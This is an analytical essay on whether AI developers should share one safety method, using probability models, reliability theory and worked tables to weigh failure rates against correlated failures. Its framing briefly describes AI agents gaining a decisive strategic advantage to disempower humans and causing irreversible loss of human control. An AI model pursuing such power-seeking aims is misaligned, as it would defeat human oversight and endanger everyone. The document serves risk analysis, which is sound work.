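# Failure probability versus failure correlation when AI developers share a safety method

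## The choice and the quantities that describe it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and each needs a safety method, which is a way to train, test and supervise a system so that it does not cause a catastrophe. The developers can all use the same method, normally the one that experts judge best (standardization), or they can use different methods (a mix). If the experts have judged well, standardization gives each developer a lower chance of catastrophic failure. It also gives every developer the same weak points, so their failures are more likely to coincide.

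If one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, positive correlation between failures lowers the total risk. A shared method that fails less often and also makes failures more correlated therefore reduces the risk in both ways. Lower failure probability has to be weighed against higher correlation only when a catastrophe takes several failures, when losses grow faster than the number of failures, or when developers learn something from using different methods.

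This goes against the usual advice in safety engineering to avoid protections that fail together. That advice is sound, but it applies to a different problem.

### A failure that nobody can undo

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its account, more capable models are more likely to act on aims that nobody meant to give them, and harder to contain when they do.

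An aviation regulator can count crashes per year, and an aircraft that crashes half as often is a clear improvement whether the crashes come singly or in clusters. After an irreversible loss of control over AI, no one could go on counting failures each year. What matters is whether such a failure ever happens, because a second would add little to the harm of the first.

The number of developers that have to fail before humanity loses control is less obvious. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. If a single AI agent has that advantage, one developer's failure is enough. Alternatively, only a group of agents might have it, either because they can coordinate or because they happen to seek power during the same period. If those agents come from different developers, several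 developers have to fail. The essay recommends working to keep any single agent from ever having that advantage alone. Success would make the world safer and change which probability people should try to reduce.

The simplest models begin with the single-agent case, in which each developer's system could cause a catastrophe on its own. Each developer either fails or does not.

### The case for sharing and the warning from engineering

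Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies racing one another may sacrifice safety for the next product, and that coordinated work can reduce risk more than separate improvements at each company. One form of collaboration Felstead lists is sharing alignment methods, the techniques that make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Sharing spreads good techniques quickly, reduces duplicated work, and "raises the safety floor across the industry". The gain comes mostly from developers who would otherwise have used a worse method. A company that already has the best method gains little from sharing it, apart from being exposed to less risk from its competitors' systems.

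This argument rests on incentives, not measured failure rates. Felstead mainly discusses a legal obstacle, the fear that US antitrust law will treat safety work between competitors as an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks most kinds of exchange would probably survive in court, but that a contract to pause development is at much greater risk.

The same list includes joint testing, which Felstead recommends partly because it avoids blind spots peculiar to one company. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this when each ran its internal evaluations on the other's public models. Sharing works well against a blind spot that only one company has, but not against one that all of them have, and it may create a common blind spot if every company adopts the same method.

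The industry is already moving towards more common practice. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, through which the US securities industry regulates itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body need not bring standardization in the sense used above, because it could set tests that every company must pass and leave each company to pass them in its own way. However, common tests may well push companies towards common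 methods.

Engineers have worried about the opposite danger, usually called common-cause failure, for more than half a century. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts that in early 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for failures that could strike several safety systems at once. The IEC, the international standards organisation for electrical technology, defines common-cause failure as the failure, from a single cause, of several items that people would otherwise have considered independent. It notes that such failures make redundancy, which means installing extra copies of a component so that a spare can take over, less effective.

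In digital control equipment, for example, a design defect can survive all normal testing and sit unnoticed in every copy of a system until an unusual event triggers it. The spare then fails together with the component it was meant to replace. The NRC guidance lists identical designs and identical copies of software among the sources of this vulnerability. If such a failure would matter to the plant's overall risk, and the applicant cannot show that another remedy is adequate, the plant must have a diverse means of doing the job, one that the same defect is unlikely to disable.

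Common-cause failures are rare but do happen. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report 2,197 events in a database that nine countries maintain. About 8% of them (173) were complete failures, in which every redundant component failed at the same time. Digital control equipment accounts for only ten events, five of them complete failures. Ten events are too few to estimate a rate, but exact copies of software are most common in this equipment. Across the database, the main causes of complete failures were human actions in design or operation, not manufacturing faults.

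The warning about correlated failure applies to protections stacked inside one system. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that layers that share all their failure modes protect no better than one layer. Similarly, a reactor cooled by five pumps is safe as long as one pump works, so making the pumps fail together endangers the plant. The warning does not carry over to five AI developers when any one AI system could cause a catastrophe. The developers are then more like five reactors, each of which can melt down by itself. Making the reactors fail together, without making any of them less reliable, leaves more occasions on which none of them fails.

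### The risk from several independent developers

The failure probability, p, is the chance that a given developer fails catastrophically over the period considered. Where standardization and the mix need separate values, p_s is the failure probability under standardization and p_m is the failure probability under the mix. N counts only the developers who build systems able to cause a catastrophe.

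Two more probabilities describe the whole group. The any-failure probability, U, is the chance that at least one of the N developers fails, and the all-failure probability is the chance that all of them do. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, U is the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose that the developers fail independently, so that learning of one failure would give nobody a reason to change the odds for the others. Let p be 10%, a round figure for easy arithmetic and not an estimate of any company's risk. Each developer then has a 90% chance of coming through safely. Two developers both come through with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and five all come through with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, about 59%. In the remaining 41% of cases at least one developer fails. In general, for independent developers,

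U = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Adding the five developers' separate 10% risks would give 50%, which is too high because it counts a case with two failures twice. If the developers fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is p^N, here one in 100,000. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 41% if one failure is enough to cause it, but almost zero if all five developers must fail.

The formula also shows how much U falls when methods improve. If p falls from 10% to 5% for all five developers, U falls from 41% to about 23%. Raising Felstead's safety floor can lower U substantially by itself. If four careful developers each have a 5% chance of failure and one careless developer has a 20% chance, multiplying their separate chances of avoiding failure and subtracting the result from 1 gives a U of about 35%. Bringing the careless developer down to 5% lowers U to 23%. Adding developers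 raises U, which reaches 65% for ten independent developers at 10%.

Risk from repeated exposure over time adds up in much the same way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* measures risk per month, and a 1% monthly risk comes to about 11% over a year.

### Measuring how far failures coincide

Developers who read the same research and hire from one another are unlikely to fail independently, and a shared safety method makes their failures even less independent. The failure correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two developers' outcomes (failure or success) are related. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if the developers always both fail or both succeed.

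For two developers with the same p, the number has a simple reading. If they are independent, both fail with probability p × p, or p². If their outcomes always match, both fail whenever one does, which happens with probability p. Correlation places the pair somewhere along the line between these two points:

probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The formula is standard in finance, where the failures are companies defaulting on their debts. In *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado use an equivalent form that solves for ρ given the joint probability.

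If p is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the probability that both developers fail is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. In 1,000 imagined futures, developers A and B would fare as follows.

| | B fails | B comes through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| **A comes through** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each developer fails in 100 futures out of 1,000, as before. At least one of them fails in 55 + 45 + 45 = 145, so U is 14.5%. Correlation changes how the failures are distributed inside the table but not the totals along its edges, which depend only on p.

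| Failure correlation ρ | Both fail | Exactly one fails | At least one fails (U) | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 19% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

As ρ goes from 0 to 1, U drops from 19% to 10%, while the chance of a joint failure rises from 1% to 10%. Both change by nine percentage points because U is the sum of the two developers' separate risks, 20%, minus the chance of a joint failure. People who agree on every number in the table can still prefer different rows, depending on how many failures they believe would end human control. Someone who believes one failure would be enough should prefer the bottom row, where the risk is about half that in the top row. Someone who believes both developers would have to fail should prefer the top row, where the risk is a tenth of that in the bottom row.

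Correlation can also be slightly negative. When p is 10%, two developers who never fail in the same future have a ρ of about −0.11 and a U of 20%. If one failure is enough, this is the worst possible case for this p.

When failures are rare, even a low ρ can mean that one developer's failure makes the other's much more likely. If one developer fails, the chance that the other also fails is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, that chance is 55%. Mori and colleagues inferred from market prices in August 2005 that each of fifty Japanese companies had a 1.65% chance of default and that the correlation between defaults was 6.55%. On those figures, one company's default would raise another's chance of default to about 8%, nearly five times its original level.

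### Questions that the two-developer table leaves open

The table keeps p fixed, but a real choice between standardization and a mix would change both p and ρ. If the shared method is better and one failure is enough, there is no trade-off. The choice is harder if the shared method turns out to be worse. The quality gap, p_s/p_m, is below 1 when the shared method is better for each developer and above 1 when it is worse. The break-even value is the quality gap or the correlation at which standardization and the mix are equally risky. How far above 1 could the quality gap go before the mix became safer?

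The answer depends partly on the source of the correlation, because a flaw in the method can affect every developer who uses it, while one developer's own mistake need not affect the others. With more than two developers, it also depends on how likely three or four are to fail together, which p and ρ don't determine. If a catastrophe requires more than one failure, the engineers' warning applies again, and someone has to decide how much quality is worth giving up for diversity. All of this assumes that people know roughly what p and ρ are for actual AI developers, and that the method experts judge best is the best.

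## Why correlation lowers the chance that at least one developer fails

If five developers each have a 5% chance of failing, then in 1,000 imagined futures each developer fails in 50, for a total of 250 failures. For N developers who each have probability p of failing, the average number of failures per future is Np.

As in the two-developer table, correlation does not affect that total, only how the failures are spread over the futures. If no two developers ever fail in the same future, the failures take up 250 futures and U is 25%. If all five always fail together, the same 250 failures fit into 50 futures and U is 5%. Independent developers seldom fail together when p is this small, so their failures take up 226 futures. In every case,

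U = Np ÷ (average number of failures in the futures that have any).

If p is fixed, U can therefore fall only if failures occur together more often. Several failures then fall in the same possible future, which leaves more futures with none.

### Averaging over an unknown failure rate

Correlation can come from an unknown that affects every developer, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Let θ be each developer's chance of failing given the true difficulty, and suppose that the developers fail independently once θ is fixed. While θ is unknown, their failures are correlated, because one failure is evidence that θ is high. The failure probability p is the average of θ over its possible values.

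For any given θ, the chance that no developer fails is (1 − θ)^N. The overall chance of no failure is the average of this quantity, written E[(1 − θ)^N]. If N is at least 2, a graph of (1 − θ)^N against θ falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A curve of this shape is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, states that the average of such a function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Therefore

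E[(1 − θ)^N] ≥ (1 − p)^N, and so U ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one developer fails when their failures are independent. With two or more developers, the two sides are equal only if θ does not vary.

Suppose θ is 1% if the problem is easy, which has probability 0.9, and 41% if it is hard, which has probability 0.1. The average is 5%. With five developers, the chance of no failure is 0.99^5, or 95.1%, if the problem is easy, and 0.59^5, or 7.1%, if it is hard. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 86.3%, so U is 13.7%. For five independent developers who each have a 5% chance of failure, U is 22.6%.

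Of 1,000 futures, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The easy futures contain 45 failures and the hard ones contain 205. The 205 failures fall in only 93 futures, because hard futures average about two failures each and a future with several failures still counts as one future in which at least one developer fails.

In this model, ρ equals the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), here 0.0144 ÷ 0.0475, or about 0.30. Moving the two possible rates further apart without changing their average raises ρ and lowers U again. If θ is 0% with probability 0.9 and 50% with probability 0.1, p is still 5%, but ρ is 0.47 and U is 9.7%.

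| How five developers at p = 5% fail | Failures in 1,000 futures | Futures with a failure | U | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 250 | 250 | 25% | 0 |
| Independently | 250 | 226 | 22.6% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| θ is 1% or 41% (ρ = 0.30) | 250 | 137 | 13.7% | 1 in 860 |
| Always together | 250 | 50 | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The last column moves the other way, again because of Jensen's inequality. Given θ, the chance that all N developers fail is θ^N, which is also convex, so varying θ raises its average. Dung and Mai give an example from AI safety in which ten techniques protect one system, each fails with probability 0.1, and harm follows only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the techniques fail independently and one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails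 more often over a more reliable one whose failures coincide with those of existing techniques. For ten developers who could each cause a catastrophe alone, going from independence to perfect correlation would instead lower the risk from 65% to 10%.

### The general theorem

Using a single θ for everyone is a simplification, since real developers differ in skill and caution. A more general result comes from reliability theory, the mathematics of how component failures cause a system to fail. A series system fails if any component fails, so the developers form a series system if one failure is enough for catastrophe. A reactor's five pumps form a parallel system, which works as long as one component does.

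Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, worked out a condition under which multiplying the components' separate probabilities errs in a known direction. They published the general theory a year later in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Let X be the list of the developers' outcomes, with 1 for a developer who comes through safely and 0 for one who fails. The outcomes are associated if

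Cov[F(X), G(X)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never go down when a developer's outcome changes from 0 to 1. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. F might record whether developer A comes through, for instance, and G whether B, C, D and E all do. Association then means that A's success never makes the success of the other four less likely.

Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a course at the University of Oslo, give a short proof of the following result for a series system. If the outcomes are associated, the chance that all five developers avoid failure is at least A's chance multiplied by the chance that the other four all do. Repeating this step for B, C and D shows that the chance for all five is at least the product of their separate chances. With 95% each, that product is 77.4%, so U is at most 22.6%. The argument also works when the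 developers have different failure probabilities.

Esary and colleagues also proved that outcomes remain associated when failures and successes are swapped. The same steps then show that the chance of all five developers failing is at least the product of their failure probabilities. Huseby and Dahl point out that an engineer who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the reliability of a series system and overestimate that of a parallel one. Most real systems combine the two, and for these Huseby and Dahl find no general rule about the direction of the error. A catastrophe that requires two of the five developers to fail is one of these mixed cases.

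Correlated failures can help or hurt a system built from several AI agents. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 trial missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was about 0.92. If a job needs both agents to succeed, this correlation makes success more likely than the product of their success rates would suggest. If one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes, the operator gets much less protection than the product of their failure rates would suggest. These figures come from copies of one model doing the same task, so they are not estimates of ρ for AI developers.

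Nobody could check every pair of functions F and G for real companies, but Esary and colleagues give an easier test. Independent quantities are associated, and so are any outcomes that depend on them in the same direction. Developers' outcomes are therefore associated if the facts that decide whether each developer fails are independent and none of them helps one developer while hurting another. These facts include how hard the problem is, how good a shared method is and how careful each company is.

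A shared method fits this description fairly well, because a hidden flaw in it is bad for everyone who uses it. Competition for staff fits less well. If one company hires most of the few good safety researchers, its risk falls while its rivals' risk rises, which pushes correlation down, possibly below zero.

### Methods that fail in different circumstances

For someone designing backups, negative correlation is better than independence. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the ideal pair of diverse systems as one in which each fails only where the other succeeds. They consider two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. Each detector misses some kinds of attack more often than others. If Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average chances of missing an attack, then

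chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of their chances of missing, taken across attacks.

The covariance is positive if the same attacks are hard for both detectors, and negative if each detector is strong where the other is weak.

The same formula applies to two developers with different safety methods. Suppose that advanced AI could be dangerous in one of two equally likely ways. Method A fails 20% of the time against one danger and never against the other, so its p is 10%. If method B has the same weakness, both developers fail with probability 2%, and U is 20% − 2%, or 18%. If method B is weak only against the other danger, the developers never fail together and U is 20%. Independent developers at 10% have a U of 19%. The complementary methods would work very well as layers inside one company, because one of them would always stop the danger, but if two companies each rely on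 one method alone, one company will be exposed whichever danger is real.

With five developers the difference is larger. If each fails with probability 10% and no two ever fail in the same future, U is the sum of their risks, 50%, compared with 41% under independence. According to *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017), when only the separate probabilities are known, the tightest limits on U are the largest single probability and the sum of them all (or 100% if the sum exceeds that). For these five developers, U must lie between 10% and 50%, depending on how their failures are related.

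Insurers rank the same possibilities in the opposite order. Fontana and Semeraro (2022), in *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions*, report that earlier work on insurance and finance called mutually exclusive losses the "safest dependence structure". An insurer pays for every loss, so it cares about the total. With five policies that each have a 10% chance of a loss, it pays for half a loss on average, whatever the correlation. If the losses are mutually exclusive, it never pays for more than one. If they always coincide, it has a 10% chance of paying for five at once, which might bankrupt it. Someone who can't survive even one loss should prefer the losses to coincide, because that makes it least likely that any occur.

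If the developers' separate risks of failure add up to more than 100%, their failures can't be mutually exclusive, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't total more than 100%. Milder negative dependence can still occur. Joag-Dev and Proschan developed a negative counterpart to association for such cases in *Negative Association of Random Variables*. One of their applications is sampling without replacement, in which drawing an item leaves fewer of that kind for the next draw. Developers who deliberately avoid one another's methods are sampling in roughly this way, since once one of them takes a bad method, the others won't choose it.

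### A secret kept on several machines

Computer security provides an independent check on this reasoning, because the same machines can form a parallel system for one purpose and a series system for another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find addresses and need only one working server to do so. Spreading the servers around the world protects the service against fires and floods, but if an attacker could enter any one of them and corrupt the rest through it, they would in effect form a series system. Secrets are vulnerable in a similar way. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter, calls replication "antithetical to confidentiality" because more copies give an attacker more opportunities.

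Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculated both risks for an industrial motor. Three sensors send the motor's position to a controller over three encrypted lines, and the controller accepts the reading that at least two lines agree on. An attacker can read the data by breaking one line but has to break two to feed the controller a false position.

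The buyer can use the same encryption product on all three lines or different ones. Suppose each product has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that the attacker knows about, and there are many products to choose from, so their flaws are close to independent. The formulas of Gashi and colleagues give these results.

| Encryption on the three lines | Attacker can read the data | Attacker can outvote the honest readings |
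|---|---|---|
| One product on all three | 10% | 10% |
| One product on two lines, another on the third | 19% | 10% |
| Three different products | 27% | 2.8% |

Each product is equally good in every row, so only the dependence between the lines changes. Using three products instead of one nearly triples the chance of a leak but cuts the chance of sabotage by almost three quarters. Using two products is worse than using one, because it raises the chance of a leak without lowering the chance of sabotage.

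The contrast is even sharper if the market offers five products and exactly one is flawed. A buyer who picks one product at random has a 20% chance of being exposed to both sabotage and a leak. If the buyer uses three different products, at most one is flawed, so sabotage is impossible. But the chance that the secret leaks rises to 60%, the sum of the three products' 20% chances of being the flawed one.

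Gashi and colleagues still recommend different products for many such systems. They calculate that when flaws are rare, diversity is worthwhile if sabotage would do more than twice as much harm as a leak, as it often would in machinery that can injure people. But their recommendation depends on the vote. If any one of five AI developers' systems could end human control, the other four can't outvote it, so the developers' situation is closer to that of protecting the secret.

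If the three lines use the same sound encryption but different keys, and the attacker has to guess the keys, the chance of a leak does not rise at all. This seems to contradict the other results, but here the attacker has a limited number of guesses and does best to use them on one line until its key is found. Those guesses are then unavailable for the other lines, so most lines are individually safer than they would be if the attacker could use every guess on each line. Accidental failures at AI companies share no such limit, so a narrow escape at one company does not reduce the danger at the next.

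### What the result requires with more than two developers

Lower p and higher ρ both reduce U. For five independent developers, halving p from 10% to 5% reduces U from 41% to 23%. Keeping p at 5% and adding a shared unknown difficulty like the one in the example above, with ρ at 0.30, reduces U further to 14%. Because higher correlation lowers U by itself, a shared method could have a somewhat higher p than the mix of methods and still give a lower U.

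For two developers, p and ρ determine U, and at a given p a higher ρ always means a lower U. With three or more, U can be higher than under independence even if every pair is positively correlated. Suppose that five developers each have a p of 10%, that all five fail together in 1.9% of futures, and that exactly one fails in another 40.5%. Every pair has a ρ of 0.1, yet U is 42.4%, slightly higher than under independence. All the correlation between pairs comes from the rare futures in which all five fail, and the other failures never coincide. If every pair instead has a ρ of exactly zero, U can reach 46%. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the general upper limit on U under pairwise independence and shows that the sum of the separate risks exceeds it by at most a third.

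Association rules out such arrangements, but it guarantees only that U is no higher than under independence. Comparing standardization at a ρ of 0.8 with a mix at 0.2 requires a further assumption about how failures cluster across the whole group. For example, it is enough that both choices follow the varying-rate model and that standardization has the same or a lower average θ, with the possible rates spread more widely around that average.

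## How much worse a shared method can be and still win

If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, a shared method can be a good deal worse than the methods it replaces and still be safer overall. Suppose five developers with different methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and the correlation between their failures is 0.2. If a shared method raised the correlation to 0.8, each developer's chance of failing could rise to almost 25% before the total risk increased. Calculating such break-even values requires a rule for how failures cluster across the whole group.

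### One draw for everyone or one draw each

The common-draw model is about the simplest such rule. An urn contains balls, a fraction p of which are black, and drawing a black ball means failure. With probability ρ, a single draw decides the outcome for all N developers. Otherwise, each developer draws separately and puts the ball back before the next one draws.

If one ball decides for everyone, at least one developer fails whenever that ball is black, which has probability p. If the developers draw separately, they are independent, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

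U = ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)^N].

The same weighting shows that ρ in this model is the failure correlation. Two developers both fail with probability p if they share a ball and p² if they don't, so the probability that both fail is ρp + (1 − ρ)p². This equals p² + ρp(1 − p), the formula given earlier for two developers with correlation ρ. Each developer draws black with probability p whether or not they share a ball, so ρ can change while p stays the same. With p fixed, U falls linearly from its value under independence to p as ρ goes from 0 to 1.

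Statisticians call this model the correlated binomial distribution. Luceño proposed it in 1995, and *Bayesian analysis of a correlated binomial model* (Diniz, Tutia and Leite, 2010) applied it to 120 soybean seedlings planted six to a pot, where neighbours competed for nutrients. The paper estimated that a seedling had a 58% chance of growing into a good plant, with a correlation of about 0.13 within a pot. In three of the twenty pots, all six plants were good. The common-draw model predicts about two such pots, compared with about one if the plants were independent. But it also predicts about one pot with no good plants, and there were none.

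*Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) compares the fits by their total squared error, which is 9.0 for independence, 4.2 for the common-draw model and 3.8 for a more flexible distribution that also allows negative correlation. Twenty pots are too few to choose between the last two. Still, the wrong prediction about empty pots points to a real weakness of the common-draw model, which puts all the dependence into cases where everyone fails or everyone succeeds.

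### Five developers, two choices

The running example has five developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five with the most computing capacity in 2025–2026. Five may be too low, because Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers. Under standardization, p is 5% and ρ is 0.8. Under the mix, p is 10% and ρ is 0.2. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

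In 1,000 imagined futures under standardization, the five developers share one draw in 800, and all five fail in 40 of those. In the other 200 they draw separately, and at least one fails in about 45. The total is 85 futures with a failure, so U is 8.5%. Under the mix, the developers share one draw in only 200 futures, and all five fail in 20 of those. In the other 800 they draw separately, and at least one fails in about 328. The total is 348 futures with a failure, so U is 34.8%.

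Standardization differs from the mix in both quality and correlation. The other two cells of the table below change only one of them.

| Any-failure probability, N = 5 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **p = 10%** | 34.8% (the mix) | 16.2% |
| **p = 5%** | 19.1% | 8.5% (standardization) |

Better quality alone would bring the mix down to 19.1%. Higher correlation alone would bring it slightly lower, to 16.2%, even though it only concentrates the same failures in fewer futures.

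The number of percentage points each change removes from U depends on the order. Halving p removes 15.7 points if it comes first, but only 7.7 if the correlation has already risen. In either order, though, each change roughly halves U, so together they divide it by about four.

### The effective number of attempts

When failures are rare, the formula becomes much easier to use. If Np is well below 1, few futures contain two independent failures, and 1 − (1 − p)^N is close to Np. Putting Np into the formula for U gives

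U ≈ p[ρ + (1 − ρ)N] = p[N − ρ(N − 1)].

The quantity in the last pair of brackets, N − ρ(N − 1), is the effective number of attempts, meaning the number of independent developers that would carry about the same any-failure risk. For five developers it is 5 when ρ is 0, and it falls by one for every increase of 0.25 in ρ, reaching 1 when ρ is 1. In the running example, the mix has 4.2 effective attempts at 10% each, which gives a risk of 42%, and standardization has 1.8 at 5% each, which gives 9%. The estimate for standardization is close to the exact 8.5%, but the estimate for the mix is well above the exact 34.8%, because with five developers at 10%, two independent failures in the same future are not rare.

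*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports measurements from a smaller case. Two steps in an AI agent's work each went wrong about 5% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.3. This gives 1.7 effective attempts and an estimated 8.5% risk that at least one step goes wrong. The exact risk is 8.3%, which is 15% lower than if the errors were independent.

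Reliability engineers have used the same expression for decades. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes the beta-factor model, which is still the default in industrial safety standards. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from events that disable the whole group at once, and that the rest are independent. In a group of N components, the rate of first failure is then N − β(N − 1) times the failure rate of a single component. When failures are rare, β and ρ are nearly equal.

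Engineers' values of β therefore give a rough idea of what counts as a high correlation. Lagos and Ávila report that β is usually between 1% and 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. They call a β of 20% "poorly separated" and 50% "stressed". By that standard, even the mix in the running example is poorly separated, and a correlation of 0.8 is higher than any in their experiments.

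Geneticists face a similar problem when they test many neighbouring points in the genome for a link with a disease. The more tests they run, the greater the chance of at least one false alarm, but neighbouring points tend to be inherited together, so the tests partly repeat one another. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) reviews several formulas for an "effective number of tests". Most give the full number when the tests are unrelated, and all give 1 when the tests are perfectly correlated. Between these extremes the results differ. For five tests whose correlations are all 0.5, one formula gives four effective tests and another gives three. N − ρ(N − 1) also gives three, but it follows from the common-draw model, and another model could give a different number.

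Having fewer effective attempts can be good or bad, depending on what an attempt can bring about. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers a person who applies to several companies, for example for a loan or a job, when all of them use the same model to judge applicants. The person has closer to one effective attempt than several, because a model that wrongly rejects them once will do so everywhere. This hurts the applicant, since a single acceptance would have been enough.

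### The quality threshold

Standardization wins if it has the lower U. When failures are rare, this means that p_s times the effective number of attempts under standardization must be below p_m times the number under the mix. Rearranging gives the threshold for the quality gap:

p_s/p_m < [N − ρ_m(N − 1)] / [N − ρ_s(N − 1)],

where ρ_s and ρ_m are the correlations under standardization and the mix. Whenever the shared method makes failures more correlated, the right-hand side is above 1, and the shared method has some room to be worse. In the running example the threshold is 4.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.3. The shared method could fail 2.3 times as often as the methods in the mix and still tie, whereas in the example it fails half as often.

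For larger probabilities, finding the break-even value requires the full formula. The next table compares a shared method with five independent developers, each with a 10% chance of failing (U = 41.0%). It gives the highest p_s at which standardization would still tie.

| ρ_s | Effective attempts | Break-even p_s, approximate | Break-even p_s, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
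| 0.5 | 3 | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 41.0% |

The approximation makes the shared method look too risky relative to the mix in the first three rows and too safe in the last. It overstates U wherever developers draw separately, because it counts a future with two independent failures twice. In the first three rows, the shared method has the higher failure probability, so double counting inflates its risk more than the mix's. In the last row, ρ_s is 1, so standardization involves no separate draws and its U is exactly p_s. Double counting then inflates only the mix's risk, from 41% to 50%.

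The two errors nearly cancel when ρ_s is about 0.9, and both shrink as failures become rarer. If the independent developers each fail with probability 1%, the approximate break-even value is 1.67% when ρ_s is 0.5 (the exact value is 1.68%) and 5% when ρ_s is 1 (the exact value is 4.9%).

At the correlations in the running example, 0.8 against 0.2, the exact break-even p_s is 24.6%. The experts who chose the shared method believing it failed 5% of the time could have underestimated its failure probability by a factor of almost five, and standardization would still be no riskier than the mix. This is true only if all that matters is the risk of at least one failure. At the break-even point, the average number of failures per future is about 1.2, up from 0.5 under the mix, and all five developers fail in about 20% of futures instead of 2%. If it took several failures to cause a catastrophe,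 a shared method with this failure probability would be a very bad choice.

### The correlation threshold

Suppose instead that the shared method's quality is known and the correlation it would create is not. U falls in a straight line as ρ rises, so the threshold has an exact formula. Let I_s be 1 − (1 − p_s)^N, the any-failure probability if developers using the shared method failed independently, and let U_m be the any-failure probability under the mix. If p_s is below U_m, standardization wins when

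ρ_s > (I_s − U_m) / (I_s − p_s).

A shared method that fails 15% of the time, 1.5 times as often as the methods in the running example's mix, would give a U of 55.6% if the five developers failed independently. Each 0.1 increase in ρ_s lowers U by about 4.1 percentage points, so U drops below the mix's 34.8% once ρ_s exceeds about 0.51.

| Failure probability of the shared method | Correlation needed to match the mix (U = 34.8%) |
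|---|---|
| 8.2% or less | none |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 15% | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.91 |
| above 34.8% | no correlation is high enough |

A shared method that fails at most 8.2% of the time matches or beats the mix even if its users fail independently. The 5% method in the running example is well below this limit, so its advantage does not depend on the guess that ρ_s is 0.8. A shared method that fails more than 34.8% of the time loses even if all five developers always fail together, because U can never be lower than a single developer's failure probability.

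Choosing between methods requires knowing the correlation only for those in the middle of the table. A shared method at 15% needs slightly more correlation than Lagos and Ávila's "stressed" equipment has to be the safer choice. Developers who use the same method might reach that level if nearly all their failures came from flaws in the method. If each company also made many mistakes of its own, the correlation might be well below that level, and the shared method would then be the riskier choice.

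### More developers

Adding developers raises the risk under both choices and changes which of the two advantages matters more. The table varies N and keeps p and ρ at their values from the running example.

| Number of developers | Mix | Better quality alone | Higher correlation alone | Standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 8.5% |
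| 10 | 54.1% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| 50 | 81.6% | 74.8% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 81% | 28% | 24% |

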